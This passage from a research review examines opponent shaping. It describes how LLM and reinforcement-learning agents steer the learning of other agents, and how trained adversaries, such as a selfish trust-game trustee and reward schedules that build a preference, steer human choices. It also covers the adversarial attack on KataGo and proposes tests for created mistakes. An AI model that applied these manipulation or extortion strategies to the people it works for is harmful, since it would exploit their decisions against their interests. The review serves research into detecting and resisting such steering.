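The payoffs may explain why a naive learner rarely makes the first move. If its partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 1 + 2p, so stag earns more only when p is above one half. Against a partner that hunts stag 20% of the time, stag earns 0.8 and hare earns 1.4. A learner that learns only from the latest episode will therefore move towards hare. ShapeLLM trains the shaper on its total reward over five episodes, so the shaper can accept low payoffs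 at first if they lead the learner to change.

The learner makes no mistake in either outcome, because its best response is to hunt whatever its partner hunts, whether hare or stag. But the shaper couldn't have earned more than 4 in this game, so helping the learner did not lower its final payoff.

### Better off and mistaken at once

The paper's other cooperative game is a harder test, because the learner still has a reason to defect. It is the prisoner's dilemma from the exploitative experiments, except that the shaper gets 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, as if it had an internal reward for reaching the best joint outcome. The learner still gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone.

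The naive learners in the baseline defected and averaged 1.00 each. When the learner played with the shaper, the learner averaged 2.86 and the shaper averaged 5.88. These averages imply that the learner cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 95%.

Whether the learner was right to cooperate depends on what the shaper would have done if the learner had defected. The paper reports average payoffs and how often each outcome occurred, but not how the shaper responded to a defection.

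Suppose the shaper would have cooperated just as often whatever the learner did. Then the learner's best response would have been to always defect, which would have earned it about 3.85 a round. It actually earned about 1 less than that, though still 1.86 more than its baseline. Its policy would also earn 0 against a later partner that always defects. The baseline learner defects against a defector, so it has no such shortfall. The shaper would therefore have created a mistake in the learner while making it better off.

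Now suppose the shaper's cooperation depends on what the learner did in the previous round. By cooperating, the learner loses 1 in the current round, and it gains 3 if the shaper cooperates in the next. Except in the final round, cooperating is worthwhile if it raises the probability that the shaper cooperates next by at least about 33 percentage points. If the shaper cooperates 95% of the time after the learner cooperates, cooperating is worthwhile as long as the shaper cooperates less than about 62% of the time after the learner defects.

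There is some reason to expect a conditional policy. If the learner defects, the shaper gets 1 by defecting too and 0 by cooperating, so it has no reason to keep cooperating with a learner that steadily defects. The researchers also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, which makes cooperating its better choice whatever the learner does. They note that this shifts the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects.

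The gain in payoff is well established, but it is unclear whether the learner ended up with a good policy. In the exploitative version, the learner kept cooperating even with a shaper that almost always defected.

### The benefit depends on what the shaper wants

The main objection to this view also comes from the two versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The learner had the same payoffs, base model and training settings in both. Its payoff was 1.00 without a shaper. With one, it went from 0.10 to 2.86 when the researchers changed the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation and some of the shaper's training settings.

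Nothing in the method protects the learner. When the learner cooperates, the shaper gets 4 by defecting, while the reward for cooperating has risen from 3 to 6. The learner does well only because the shaper now gets more by cooperating with it than by exploiting it.

One alternative is to change the learner's incentives by paying it, which Zhang and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work on steering. Under the original payoffs, the learner loses 1 and the other player gains 3 each time the learner cooperates. If the other player always defects but pays 1.5 for each cooperative move, the learner gets 1.5 a round and the payer gets 2.5, compared with 1 each under mutual defection. Cooperating is then the learner's best choice in every round, so it gains without making a mistake. This lasts only while the payments continue. If they stop without warning, the payer profits until the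 learner goes back to defecting.

Another safeguard is to stop the shaper from changing its policy. The Good Shepherd works this way. Balaguer and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as an agent for mechanism design, which means setting the rules of an interaction so that self-interested players reach an outcome the designer wants. In Khan and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the Good Shepherd left the learner much better off than another naive learner did. An agent with a fixed policy can gain from a learner's adaptation only by making some behaviour rewarding for the learner. It can't wait until the learner cooperates and then withdraw the reward. It can still keep the larger share, but a learner with enough time to adapt should do no worse than its security level.

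### Shapers that meet other shapers

Defenders of shaping also reply that exploitation works best on naive learners. If both players shape, neither is an easy victim, and each can gain by rewarding the other for cooperating. LOLA agents often learned something like tit-for-tat with each other. Lu and colleagues found that two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 each in the prisoner's dilemma, and most of their final policies were also close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each, while two ordinary PPO learners scored 4.25.

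Lu and colleagues used a training schedule to get this result. They first paired each M-FOS agent only with naive learners, then gradually raised the chance of pairing it with another M-FOS agent until all its partners were shapers. They introduced this schedule because independent learning in such games is unstable and depends heavily on where the agents start.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents can learn to cooperate without any purpose-built shaping method. Their agents are sequence models that read the full history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. It had to infer from the play which kind of opponent it faced. Across ten random seeds, the learning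 agents came to cooperate with each other.

They did so under two training methods. One was a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the other, called Predictive Policy Improvement, the model learns to predict how games unfold and then simulates what would follow each action. The agent chooses action a with probability proportional to

p(a) · exp(β Q̂(a)),

where p(a) is the model's prediction of how likely the agent is to take the action, Q̂(a) is the average payoff in the simulations, and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. The model then trains on the games that result.

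To explain the cooperation, Weis and colleagues reproduced it in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed policies. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and move to a best response, with no change to its parameters. This is in-context learning, and it does the job that gradient steps do for a naive learner.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, drawing the frozen agent into cooperating on unequal terms.
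3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Within a game, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and their parameter updates then reinforced the change.

This suggests that being open to steering can help an agent as well as harm it. The frozen agent loses out because it adapts to its opponent, but adapting is the right response to a fixed policy. When both players adapt, their adaptability gives each a reason to reward the other. A player that never adapted would be safe from extortion, but its partner would have no reason to offer it anything.

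The cooperation seems fragile, though. It collapsed into defection when Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start what kind of opponent they faced, including whether it was another learning agent. An agent with this information doesn't have to adapt to find it out, so its partner has less to shape. If that explanation is right, agents that can recognise each other might stop cooperating. Cooperation also collapsed when agents trained only with another learner, but that test removed some preliminary training as well as the varied opponents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. All these results come from a single game with two actions.

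### A simulated economy

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* gives a larger example using InvestESG, a simulation in which, by default, five companies and three investors face rising climate risk over a hundred years. Companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing the risk, and all companies benefit when any one of them does so.

With the default settings, this was barely a dilemma. Agents behaved much the same even when the researchers added very large rewards for green investment. In a simplified model, they proved that the outcome depends on how much risk each dollar removes. If it removes very little, spending is a waste for everyone, and if it removes enough, a company will spend out of self-interest. The dilemma arises only in between, when spending benefits the group but costs the company more than it gets back. In the full simulation, the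 researchers had to make mitigation 70 times as effective as the default to produce a dilemma.

In this version, agents using Advantage Alignment, which builds reciprocity into an ordinary learning rule, ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners. They also spread investment more evenly across companies. They reached the same final climate risk while spending less on mitigation, because they timed their spending better and shared the cost.

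That is an odd way to solve a social dilemma, because selfish players should spend too little, and the researchers describe the ordinary learners as spending too much. The gain therefore looks more like better coordination than like resistance to the temptation to underspend. Every agent also used the shaping rule, with all companies sharing one set of parameters and all investors another, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shaper would help a naive learner.

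Part of the cooperation may not come from shaping at all. Write b for the average of the running sum of its own past advantages that an Advantage Alignment agent uses to weight the other players' advantages. On average, the agent then favours actions according to

its own advantage + βγb × (the sum of the others' advantages).

If βγb equals 1, this is the same as maximising everyone's total reward. If the estimates of future reward were accurate, b would be 0. But early in training, the estimates lag behind the improving policy, so results keep exceeding them and b is positive. This biases the agents towards helping each other just when they might otherwise settle into defection.

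Because of this bias, we can't credit the whole gain to agents influencing what others learn. But the bias can't be the whole explanation either, because agents that maximised total reward from the start found worse outcomes once there were more than two companies and two investors.

### When shapers make each other worse off

The reply from self-play can fail badly in Chicken. In Lu and colleagues' version, each player loses 100 in a crash, and every other outcome is zero-sum. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, so they crashed in about 86% of rounds. Two naive learners averaged about 0.

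LOLA scored 0.94 against a naive learner by going straight early, but when two LOLA agents play each other, neither swerves. Each agent's failure to swerve is a mistake by any of the three standards, and naive learners in the same game did not make it.

Two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01 in Chicken, so shapers don't have to end up this way. Whether shapers cooperate with each other therefore depends on the method and how it is trained, and their cooperation does not protect a naive learner.

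### One shaper among several learners

With more players, a shaper can raise the group's total payoff while exploiting some of its members. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended the Shaper method to groups of three to five and tested it in four games. The main measure was global welfare, based on everyone's combined payoffs.

Their prisoner's dilemma shows why that measure can mislead. Defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating, and a player also earns 2 more for each other player who cooperates. Suppose a shaper persuades one learner to cooperate while the other two players defect. Compared with mutual defection, the learner loses 1 and the other two gain 2 each, so total welfare rises by 3 even though the learner is worse off.

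If the shaper persuades both learners to cooperate while it defects, each learner gains 1 and the shaper gains 4, so everyone is better off than before. But unless the shaper would respond to a defection, both learners are making a mistake, because either could gain another point by defecting. If all three players had cooperated, each would have gained 3.

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a single shaper generally raised welfare above what naive learners reached alone, but this gain was smaller in larger groups. In every three-player game, the shaper did better than its co-players by exploiting them. When it couldn't exploit them, it sometimes accepted a lower payoff to avoid an outcome that was bad for everyone.

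Shapers had the most trouble in games where cooperation helps only if enough players join in. One is a version of the tragedy of the commons, in which a shared resource survives if enough players contribute to protecting it. The difficulty depends on the share of players needed as well as the size of the group. One version needed at least three of four players to cooperate, and another needed at least three of five. If everyone acts at random, this happens 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five, so the larger group is more likely to reach the good outcome by chance.

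Adding shapers helped in Snowdrift, a game where one player has to clear a blocked road and everyone benefits. Souly and colleagues explain that the shapers could better coordinate on which naive learner to exploit. The learner that ends up shovelling may be making no mistake, since shovelling alone is still better than leaving the road blocked.

In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. It fell when shapers were in the majority, because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. The training method may have encouraged this exploitation. Souly and colleagues trained the shapers in fixed groups, kept the groups that did best, and never had shapers from different groups play each other. This gave shapers an incentive to work together against the naive learners, unlike a setting where two independent shapers learn to reciprocate.

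## Experiments that steer human learners

People also learn from earlier rounds of play, so an algorithm that predicts their choices can use those predictions to plan its own moves. No published experiment appears to have tested an algorithm called opponent shaping on human players. The closest work comes from psychology. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs to steer people in three simple tasks, then tested the programs on volunteers. They call these programs adversaries, but the programs do much the same job as a shaper.

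Training an adversary takes far more practice than people can provide. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore worked in three stages:

1. They fitted a recurrent neural network to records of people doing the task with no adversary. The network predicts a person's next choice from what that person has done and seen so far.
2. They froze the network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning.
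3. They ran the adversary on new people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. In two of the three tasks, the network followed each person's choices as they happened and gave the adversary a running summary of that person's history.

### Equal rewards, unequal choices

In the first task, people chose 100 times between two squares. After each choice they saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary decided before each choice whether each square would pay, and people saw the result only for the square they picked. The adversary's goal was to make them pick one square, the target, as often as possible. The software forced it to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square.

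The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time on average. Dezfouli and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected if participants chose both squares equally often, not with a separate control group. Both squares had the same number of rewards available, so the preference must have come from the timing of the rewards.

The adversary assigned equal numbers of rewards to the two squares, but a person could receive more from one than the other, because a reward on the square they didn't pick was lost. In simulations against the fitted network, the adversary first rewarded choices of the target square until the simulated person settled on it. It then "burned" the other square's rewards by placing them when the simulated person was unlikely to pick that square. If the simulated person switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

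Suppose a person picks the target with probability 0.9 in the first 50 of 100 trials and 0.5 in the last 50, for an expected total of 70 times. The adversary has 50 rewards to place, and it puts one on each square in 25 of the first 50 trials. The person can then expect 22.5 rewards from 70 choices of the target and 2.5 from 30 choices of the other square. These are reward rates of about 32% and 8%, so anyone who judged the squares by experience would prefer the target, even though each square had a reward in exactly a quarter of the trials.

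Against the adversary, the fitted network chose the target 76.4% of the time, more often than people did. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those in the test. They also warn that an adversary can push people into situations that the training data don't cover, where the network predicts poorly. An adversary with a better model of people might therefore steer them further.

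They also trained an adversary against a Q-learner. It got the Q-learner to choose the target option 73.4% of the time, but the network fitted to people only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for people got a Q-learner to choose the target only 55.2% of the time. Each adversary seems to have exploited something specific to how the learner it trained against learns, which fits the view that the weakness is already in the learning rule.

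### The choice-engineering competition

The two-square task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to test whether quantitative models of learning are more effective than psychological rules of thumb for influencing people's choices. Entrants had to assign 25 rewards to each of two options over 100 trials, and the entry that produced the strongest average preference for the target option would win. They could submit either a fixed schedule, of which about 6 × 10⁴⁶ satisfy the rules, or a program that reacted to each person's choices.

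*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning entry, a program called RaCaS. Of the 3,521 people in the competition, 262 faced RaCaS, and they chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate that Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary achieved. The designers of RaCaS did no training and relied instead on a hunch that people like regular patterns. The target gave a reward on every second click at first, and later on every third, fourth or fifth. If someone tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they came back. Rewards were available on the other option only when the target also had one, or near the end.

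According to Technion UK (2025), the winner was instead a schedule based on CATIE, a model of choice that combines several behavioural tendencies. This schedule reportedly beat those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. The two accounts agree only if Technion UK is describing the fixed schedules, which seems likely. In Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' comparison, the leading fixed schedule reached roughly 65%, about five percentage points below the better of two versions of RaCaS. A reward schedule written before the experiment can therefore bias people nearly as well as a program that tracks their choices.

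#### Did the preference cost anything?

Under these rules, anyone who picked the same option all 100 times would have collected exactly 25 rewards. People facing RaCaS collected about 25.4 on average, so the average participant had no regret, because sticking to either option would not have earned more. The average participant also had no policy regret, which accounts for how the program would have reacted to different choices, because the program had to assign 25 rewards to each option whatever the person did.

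They did, however, collect fewer rewards than people who faced the other entries. The table gives the average number of rewards collected. "Little preference" means that a person chose the target in 40% to 60% of trials.

| | Little preference | Stronger preference |
|---|---|---|
| **RaCaS** | 28.0 | 24.6 |
| **All other entries** | 30.6 | 28.6 |

A person can usually beat 25 by noticing which option is currently paying and switching to it. RaCaS made this harder by hiding the other option's rewards. Participants who kept exploring could still find some of those rewards in the last trials, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people lost money because the pattern attracted them. The link between preference and earnings is partly built into the task, because a person who never switches must end on 25. The loss was also only about three or four cents.

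The competition is therefore mixed evidence that steering creates mistakes people would not otherwise have made. RaCaS created a preference that participants had no reason to hold beforehand, and they probably earned less than they would have under another schedule. But they were following the evidence available to them, so their choices were mistakes only by a demanding standard. And if people are drawn to regular patterns, RaCaS used a tendency they already had. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this attraction to patterns from other explanations, such as a dislike of risk or a wish to feel in control.

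### Errors from the order of trials

Dezfouli and colleagues' second task had right and wrong answers, so mistakes are easier to define. People saw 350 shapes one after another. They had to press the space bar for nine shapes in ten and hold back for the rest, the "no-go" shapes. The adversary could change the order of the shapes but not the number of each kind. It received no information about the person, so it couldn't react to anything they did.

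The 139 people who saw the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for the 770 people who saw the no-go shapes at random points. Both groups saw 35 no-go shapes, so the extra 2.2 errors can't come from a greater number of difficult trials. The comparison has two weaknesses. The group of 770 also supplied the data for the fitted network, so it was not a fresh control group, and in both groups the researchers kept only people with fewer than 32 errors.

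The adversary got more errors by moving no-go shapes towards the end of the task. People in the comparison group already made more errors on no-go shapes late in the task, perhaps because they were tired or bored. The simplest explanation is that the adversary exploited this existing weakness by putting more of the difficult trials there. But seeing fewer no-go shapes early on might also have strengthened the habit of pressing, in which case the order itself made people worse at the late trials and some of the weakness would be new. The total number of errors can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing error rates on no-go shapes at the same point in the task could, because only the second explanation predicts a higher rate under the adversary's order.

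In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues used very small recurrent networks to analyse adversarial versions of both tasks. They found that people's behaviour at baseline predicted how easily an adversary could steer them, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% who resisted had been close to indifferent at baseline. This suggests that people were vulnerable before they met the adversary. But George and colleagues also argue that the adversary changes how people respond to outcomes. In the two-option task, the network settles towards a particular preference when no reward comes, and that preference changed sign under the adversary. This would be evidence that the adversary changed people if the network reflects the people themselves, but the network may also differ because it was fitted to unusual rewards.

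### A selfish and a fair trustee

The third task is the closest to opponent shaping because it is a game between two players with their own payoffs. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee chooses how much to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, which could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of what it received.

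Sending money pays only if the trustee returns more than a third of the amount received. An investor who sends nothing keeps all 20 units each round, so the investor's security level, the total they can guarantee themselves, is 200 for the whole game.

Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing with a trustee that chose its repayments at random. They tended to send more after a larger repayment. This is a simple way to learn whom to trust, but a trustee can exploit it. The researchers then trained two adversaries against a network fitted to these games. One maximised its own earnings and played with 209 people. The other minimised the difference between the two players' final earnings and played with 155 people.

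The selfish adversary began with high repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. If an investor sent very little early on, the adversary returned up to 75% to encourage them. M-FOS used much the same plan in the prisoner's dilemma.

The fair adversary also started generously, but it did so because it had to persuade people to invest enough for it to equalise earnings. If an investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning a third leaves each player with 20. But if the investor sends fewer than 5, the trustee ends up with less than the investor even if it returns nothing. Later, the fair adversary made repayments in proportion to what people sent.

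Both adversaries achieved their goals. The selfish one earned significantly more than the random or fair trustee, and the fair one left a significantly smaller gap than the random or selfish trustee. As with ShapeLLM, the outcome for the learner depended on the goal the researchers had set.

The selfish adversary's higher earnings do not by themselves show that it steered the investors. The random trustee returned half of what it received on average, so a trustee that kept more would have earned more unless people stopped investing. The adversary's shift from generous to meagre repayments is better evidence, because generous early repayments make sense for a selfish player only if they raise later investments. The paper's statistical tests do not compare the investors' earnings with the 200 units they could have kept, so they do not show whether trusting the adversary cost the investors anything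 overall.

All three tasks were short, and people had little reason to think hard about them. Dezfouli and colleagues paid each participant 40 cents, plus one cent for each smiley face or unit earned in the two tasks with rewards. People might be more careful with more at stake, and an adversary with more time might learn more about them. Each task ended when the adversary stopped, so the results don't show whether people would have kept the preference or misplaced trust with a different partner.

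### People who refuse to be extorted

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people give in to extortion when cooperating is their most profitable reply. Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what kind of opponent they had. About half faced a strongly or mildly extortionate program. The rest faced a generous one, which also rewards cooperation but never earns more than the other player.

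*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022), which reanalyses the experiment, reports that each player got €0.30 for mutual cooperation and €0.10 for mutual defection. If only one defected, that player got €0.50 and the other got nothing.

The extortioners earned more than the people they played, as theory predicts. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners, because people cooperated with them in 67.7% of rounds, compared with 34.2% for the extortioners. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortioners never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing generous programs.

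A student who always cooperated with the strong extortioner could expect about €0.19 a round, while the extortioner would get about €0.37. The students' total earnings work out at about €0.13 a round, and the extortioner averaged €0.19. By not cooperating fully, the students gave up about 6 cents a round and cost the extortioner about 18. Hilbe and colleagues call this a form of costly punishment.

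Students may have cooperated less with the extortioners because they hadn't had time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives, yet people learned to cooperate with them. But the extortioners opened with defection and always defected after the student had defected, while the generous programs opened with cooperation and sometimes cooperated even after a defection. Students cooperated in 81.1% of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22.0% otherwise. Anyone who responds this way will cooperate less with an extortioner, even without noticing that the terms are unfair. Fairness probably mattered too, since more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

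The students earned less than a best response would have earned them, but more than the €0.10 that defecting guaranteed. This was not clearly a mistake. A student who cared about equal shares may have been willing to give up money for them. None of the students knew that the program couldn't change, and refusing bad terms can be sensible when an opponent might offer better ones.

Punishing extortion by defecting doesn't always work against people, either. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), the extortioners were human players, some of whom could win a €10 bonus. Their partners again defected at their own expense, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. They earned less than generous players without the bonus, but more with it.

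Other experiments found conditions in which extortion succeeds. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite ranking to Hilbe and colleagues. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people do try to extort each other, but that they succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse.

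People also seem to resist less when their opponent has more power. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) included a treatment in which players could be replaced. The 13 players in the stronger position who behaved extortionately earned 27.1 cents, against 22.1 for the 16 who didn't. The extortionate players' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1, yet cooperated in 59.2% of rounds, no less often than the partners of the other 16. The researchers grouped players by how they had behaved, so some of the difference may come from the partners they happened to have.

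## How to tell a created mistake from an exposed weakness

Most shaping experiments report what each player earned while they played together. If the learner earned little, it may have already had a fault, learned one from the shaper, or played well but got a poor deal. Four tests can help separate these cases: freezing the learner, removing the shaper's reason to shape, training an identical copy of the learner with a different opponent, and tracking the learner after the shaper leaves. Researchers have run versions of the first three.

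### Freezing the learner

An opponent can't change what a learner learns if the learner has stopped updating. If the opponent still wins, it must be using a weakness that was there when the learner stopped.

The clearest example is an attack on KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human, described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). The researchers kept KataGo's network fixed and trained an adversary on games against it. The adversary could query the network about any position but could not see its weights. Its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by luring KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones.

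A high win rate alone could mean that the adversary was the better player, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the results were circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. They found that the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and most amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary was therefore exploiting a particular blind spot. KataGo's policy never changed, so the blind spot must have existed before the adversary played KataGo, which makes it an exposed weakness.

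It has proved hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The updated program never lost to the original adversary, but new adversaries beat it. One used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games when KataGo used a moderate amount of search.
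- The researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. They then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program. It won 81% of games at the same search setting, though only 4% when the program searched eight times as much.
- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. It lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it.

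The nine rounds also suggest a way to tell when a weakness first appeared. Tseng and colleagues found that later adversaries could generally beat earlier versions of the program too. The defensive training therefore probably fixed some weaknesses without creating the ones that later adversaries exploited, which were there from the start. Researchers could test a shaped learner the same way by saving a copy after every update and running one exploiting opponent against all the copies.

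No shaping study appears to have done this, but *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* gives its learners' starting probabilities, which allow a rough substitute. In the prisoner's dilemma, one language-model learner began by cooperating about a quarter of the time. If it had kept its starting probabilities, no opponent could have averaged more than about 2.5 points a round against it. After training, the shaper averaged 3.98. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point a round, so the learner's starting policy could account for at most about half of the shaper's gain over mutual defection.

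A failed attack proves less than a successful one. The defended versions of KataGo looked safe until someone trained a new adversary. The timing of the freeze also matters, because the shaper could already have influenced the learner by then. Khan and colleagues froze their learner after two episodes with the shaper, so their result shows that the shaper could exploit the learner's policy, but not how the learner came to have it.

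Fixing a network's parameters doesn't always stop it from learning. The agent that Weis and colleagues froze went on adapting within each game, which left it open to extortion. The language-model learners saw only the previous round, so freezing their parameters would have been enough to stop them from learning. If a learner had a longer memory, researchers would also have to hide earlier rounds from it.

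A learner can pass this test and still have a dangerous update rule. The gradient learner in the matching-pennies example began with a policy that nobody could beat, and started losing only after it began to update.

### Removing the reason to shape

Some methods have a shaping term that researchers can switch off. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* uses a version of Advantage Alignment in which setting β to zero leaves an ordinary learning rule. LOLA without its shaping term is a naive learner, so Foerster and colleagues' comparison of the two already tests the effect of removing it. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the term made the learner worse off.

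M-FOS and ShapeLLM have no separate shaping term to remove, so the equivalent test is to shorten the training horizon, for example by rewarding the shaper for one episode at a time, then two, then five. If the learner lost just as much to an agent trained on single episodes, planning around the learner's updates could not explain the loss.

The better-informed naive learner in the language-model study comes close to this, but it lacked both the shaper's memory across episodes and its longer horizon. Testing an agent that has the memory but is rewarded for each episode separately would show which of the two matters.

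Khan and colleagues instead tested their shaper with its memory cleared between episodes. In matching pennies with episodes of only two rounds, it won 0.5 a round with its memory intact and nothing with it cleared. With episodes of 100 rounds, it won 0.5 either way, because a long episode gave it time to work out how the learner was currently playing. Clearing the memory removes information that a shaper may or may not need, but doesn't change its goal of earning as much as possible over the whole run.

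Switching shaping off also changes how the agent's whole policy develops, and may make the agent a weaker player. If the learner's losses shrink, the cause could be either the lack of shaping or a weaker opponent.

### A twin with a different opponent

To say that a shaper created a mistake, researchers need to know how the same learner would have turned out without that shaper. If the learner is software, they can find out by copying its starting parameters and training the copy with the same update rule against a different opponent.

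Choosing that opponent is the hard part. Another beginner is a poor comparison for a learner that faces an expert, because an opponent's skill alone can hold a beginner back, as it did in the Coin Game. Khan and colleagues partly addressed this by training two naive learners together until they were experienced, freezing one, and training a new beginner against it.

They used this comparison in the Coin Game and in two larger grid games based on the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. In the larger games, players collect coins that stand for actions and then confront each other. A player's coins set the probability of each action, so a player with one "cooperate" coin and three "defect" coins has a 25% chance of cooperating. The table shows the learner's average payoff per episode.

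| Learner's opponent | Coin Game | Grid prisoner's dilemma | Grid matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Another beginner** | 0.26 | 5.56 | 0.10 |
| **Experienced naive learner** | −0.30 | 6.96 | 0.17 |
| **Shaper** | −3.35 | 21.49 | −0.14 |

In the Coin Game, the learner lost about half a point by facing an experienced player and about three more by facing the shaper, so the opponent's ordinary experience explains little of the loss. In the grid prisoner's dilemma, the learner earned three times as much with the shaper as with the experienced naive learner. The shaper did this by picking up almost all the coins early in the run, especially the "defect" coins. The learner was left with "cooperate" coins, earned some reward while holding them, and learned to collect more.

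But the experienced naive learner was weaker than the shaper. It earned 0.70 in the Coin Game, where the shaper earned 4.63, and its policy was fixed while the shaper could adapt during the run. A fairer opponent would have the shaper's network, memory and amount of practice, but would be trained to maximize its reward within each episode separately. Researchers could check that the two were equally strong by comparing their results against frozen learners, since neither could then benefit from an update.

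They would also need many pairs of twins, because a single learner and its twin could differ by chance, as the naive learners in the language-model version of Chicken did.

Even with ideal opponents, the payoffs two learners earn against different players don't show what each has learned. The score of −3.35 in the Coin Game partly reflects how good the shaper was at reaching coins. Both learners have to play the same opponents before their policies can be compared.

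### After the shaper has gone

In the remaining test, researchers remove the shaper, freeze the learner and its twin, and pair each with the same new opponents. They then let both train again and measure how quickly any gap between their scores closes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the new opponents should include one that always defects and one that plays tit-for-tat. A learner that always cooperates looks faultless with tit-for-tat, but against the defector it scores one point less each round than it would by defecting.

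No published study of opponent shaping appears to have run this test. The language-model study tested each agent only against the partner it had trained with. It lengthened the games from 20 rounds to 100, and the learner in the prisoner's dilemma still averaged only 0.09 a round. The fault therefore remained after the learner had stopped updating, but the learner was still playing the same shaper. Khan and colleagues' main experiments paired trained shapers with fresh learners and with other shapers, but did not pair the shaped learners with new opponents.

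A shaped language model may be slow to recover. The payoffs in the main prisoner's dilemma result imply that the learner cooperated in at least 99.5% of rounds, and it collected 100 rounds of experience before each update. If it kept cooperating at that rate with a new partner that always defected, at least 60% of its early updates would contain no defection of its own to learn from. However, the training method penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which was probably less one-sided, so the penalty might help it recover.

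Two studies from outside opponent shaping show how widely recovery can vary. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a learner playing Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker. The learner averaged −0.035 before the researchers removed some of its actions and −0.927 afterward. When they restored the actions 5,000 episodes later, the learner recovered within four episodes.

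*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) trained networks to follow conduct learned from people, then began rewarding them only for completing tasks. Networks that trained only on the new experience dropped the conduct almost completely within five exposures to each situation. Networks that also retrained on stored earlier experience still followed the conduct almost without exception.

How long a mistake learned from a shaper lasts depends partly on how the learner uses past experience. The mistake might disappear after a few updates, or it might last as long as the learner keeps retraining on its old games. A mistake that disappears quickly can still have been created by the shaper, and it may have lost the learner a lot of reward while it lasted.

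### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A buyer meets the same seller for 100 rounds. Each round, the seller offers an item worth 10 points to the buyer at a whole-number price. The buyer either buys, gaining 10 minus the price, or refuses and gains 0.

Before and after these 100 rounds, researchers pause the buyer's learning and test it with a different seller, which asks 6 half the time and 12 the other half. A buyer that buys only at 6 earns an average of 2 per round, the best possible result. One that buys at both prices earns an average of 1.

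The learner meets a shaping seller. Its twin meets a seller that simply charges the highest price the buyer will accept in the current round. Consider three kinds of buyer:

- **Exposed weakness.** The buyer already pays up to 12 when it arrives. Both sellers charge 12 throughout, and the buyer learns too slowly to change within 100 rounds.
- **Created mistake.** The buyer starts by refusing any price above 9. The shaper charges 5 for 20 rounds, which builds up a habit of buying, and then 12 for the other 80. The twin's seller charges 9 throughout.
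- **Loss without a mistake.** The buyer starts by refusing any price above 7, in the hope of better terms. The shaper asks 9 and would never accept less. After ten rounds without a purchase, the buyer gives in. The twin's seller charges 7 throughout.

The table shows average payoffs per round.

| | Test before | During contact | Test after | Test after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposed weakness: learner** | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
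| **Exposed weakness: twin** | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
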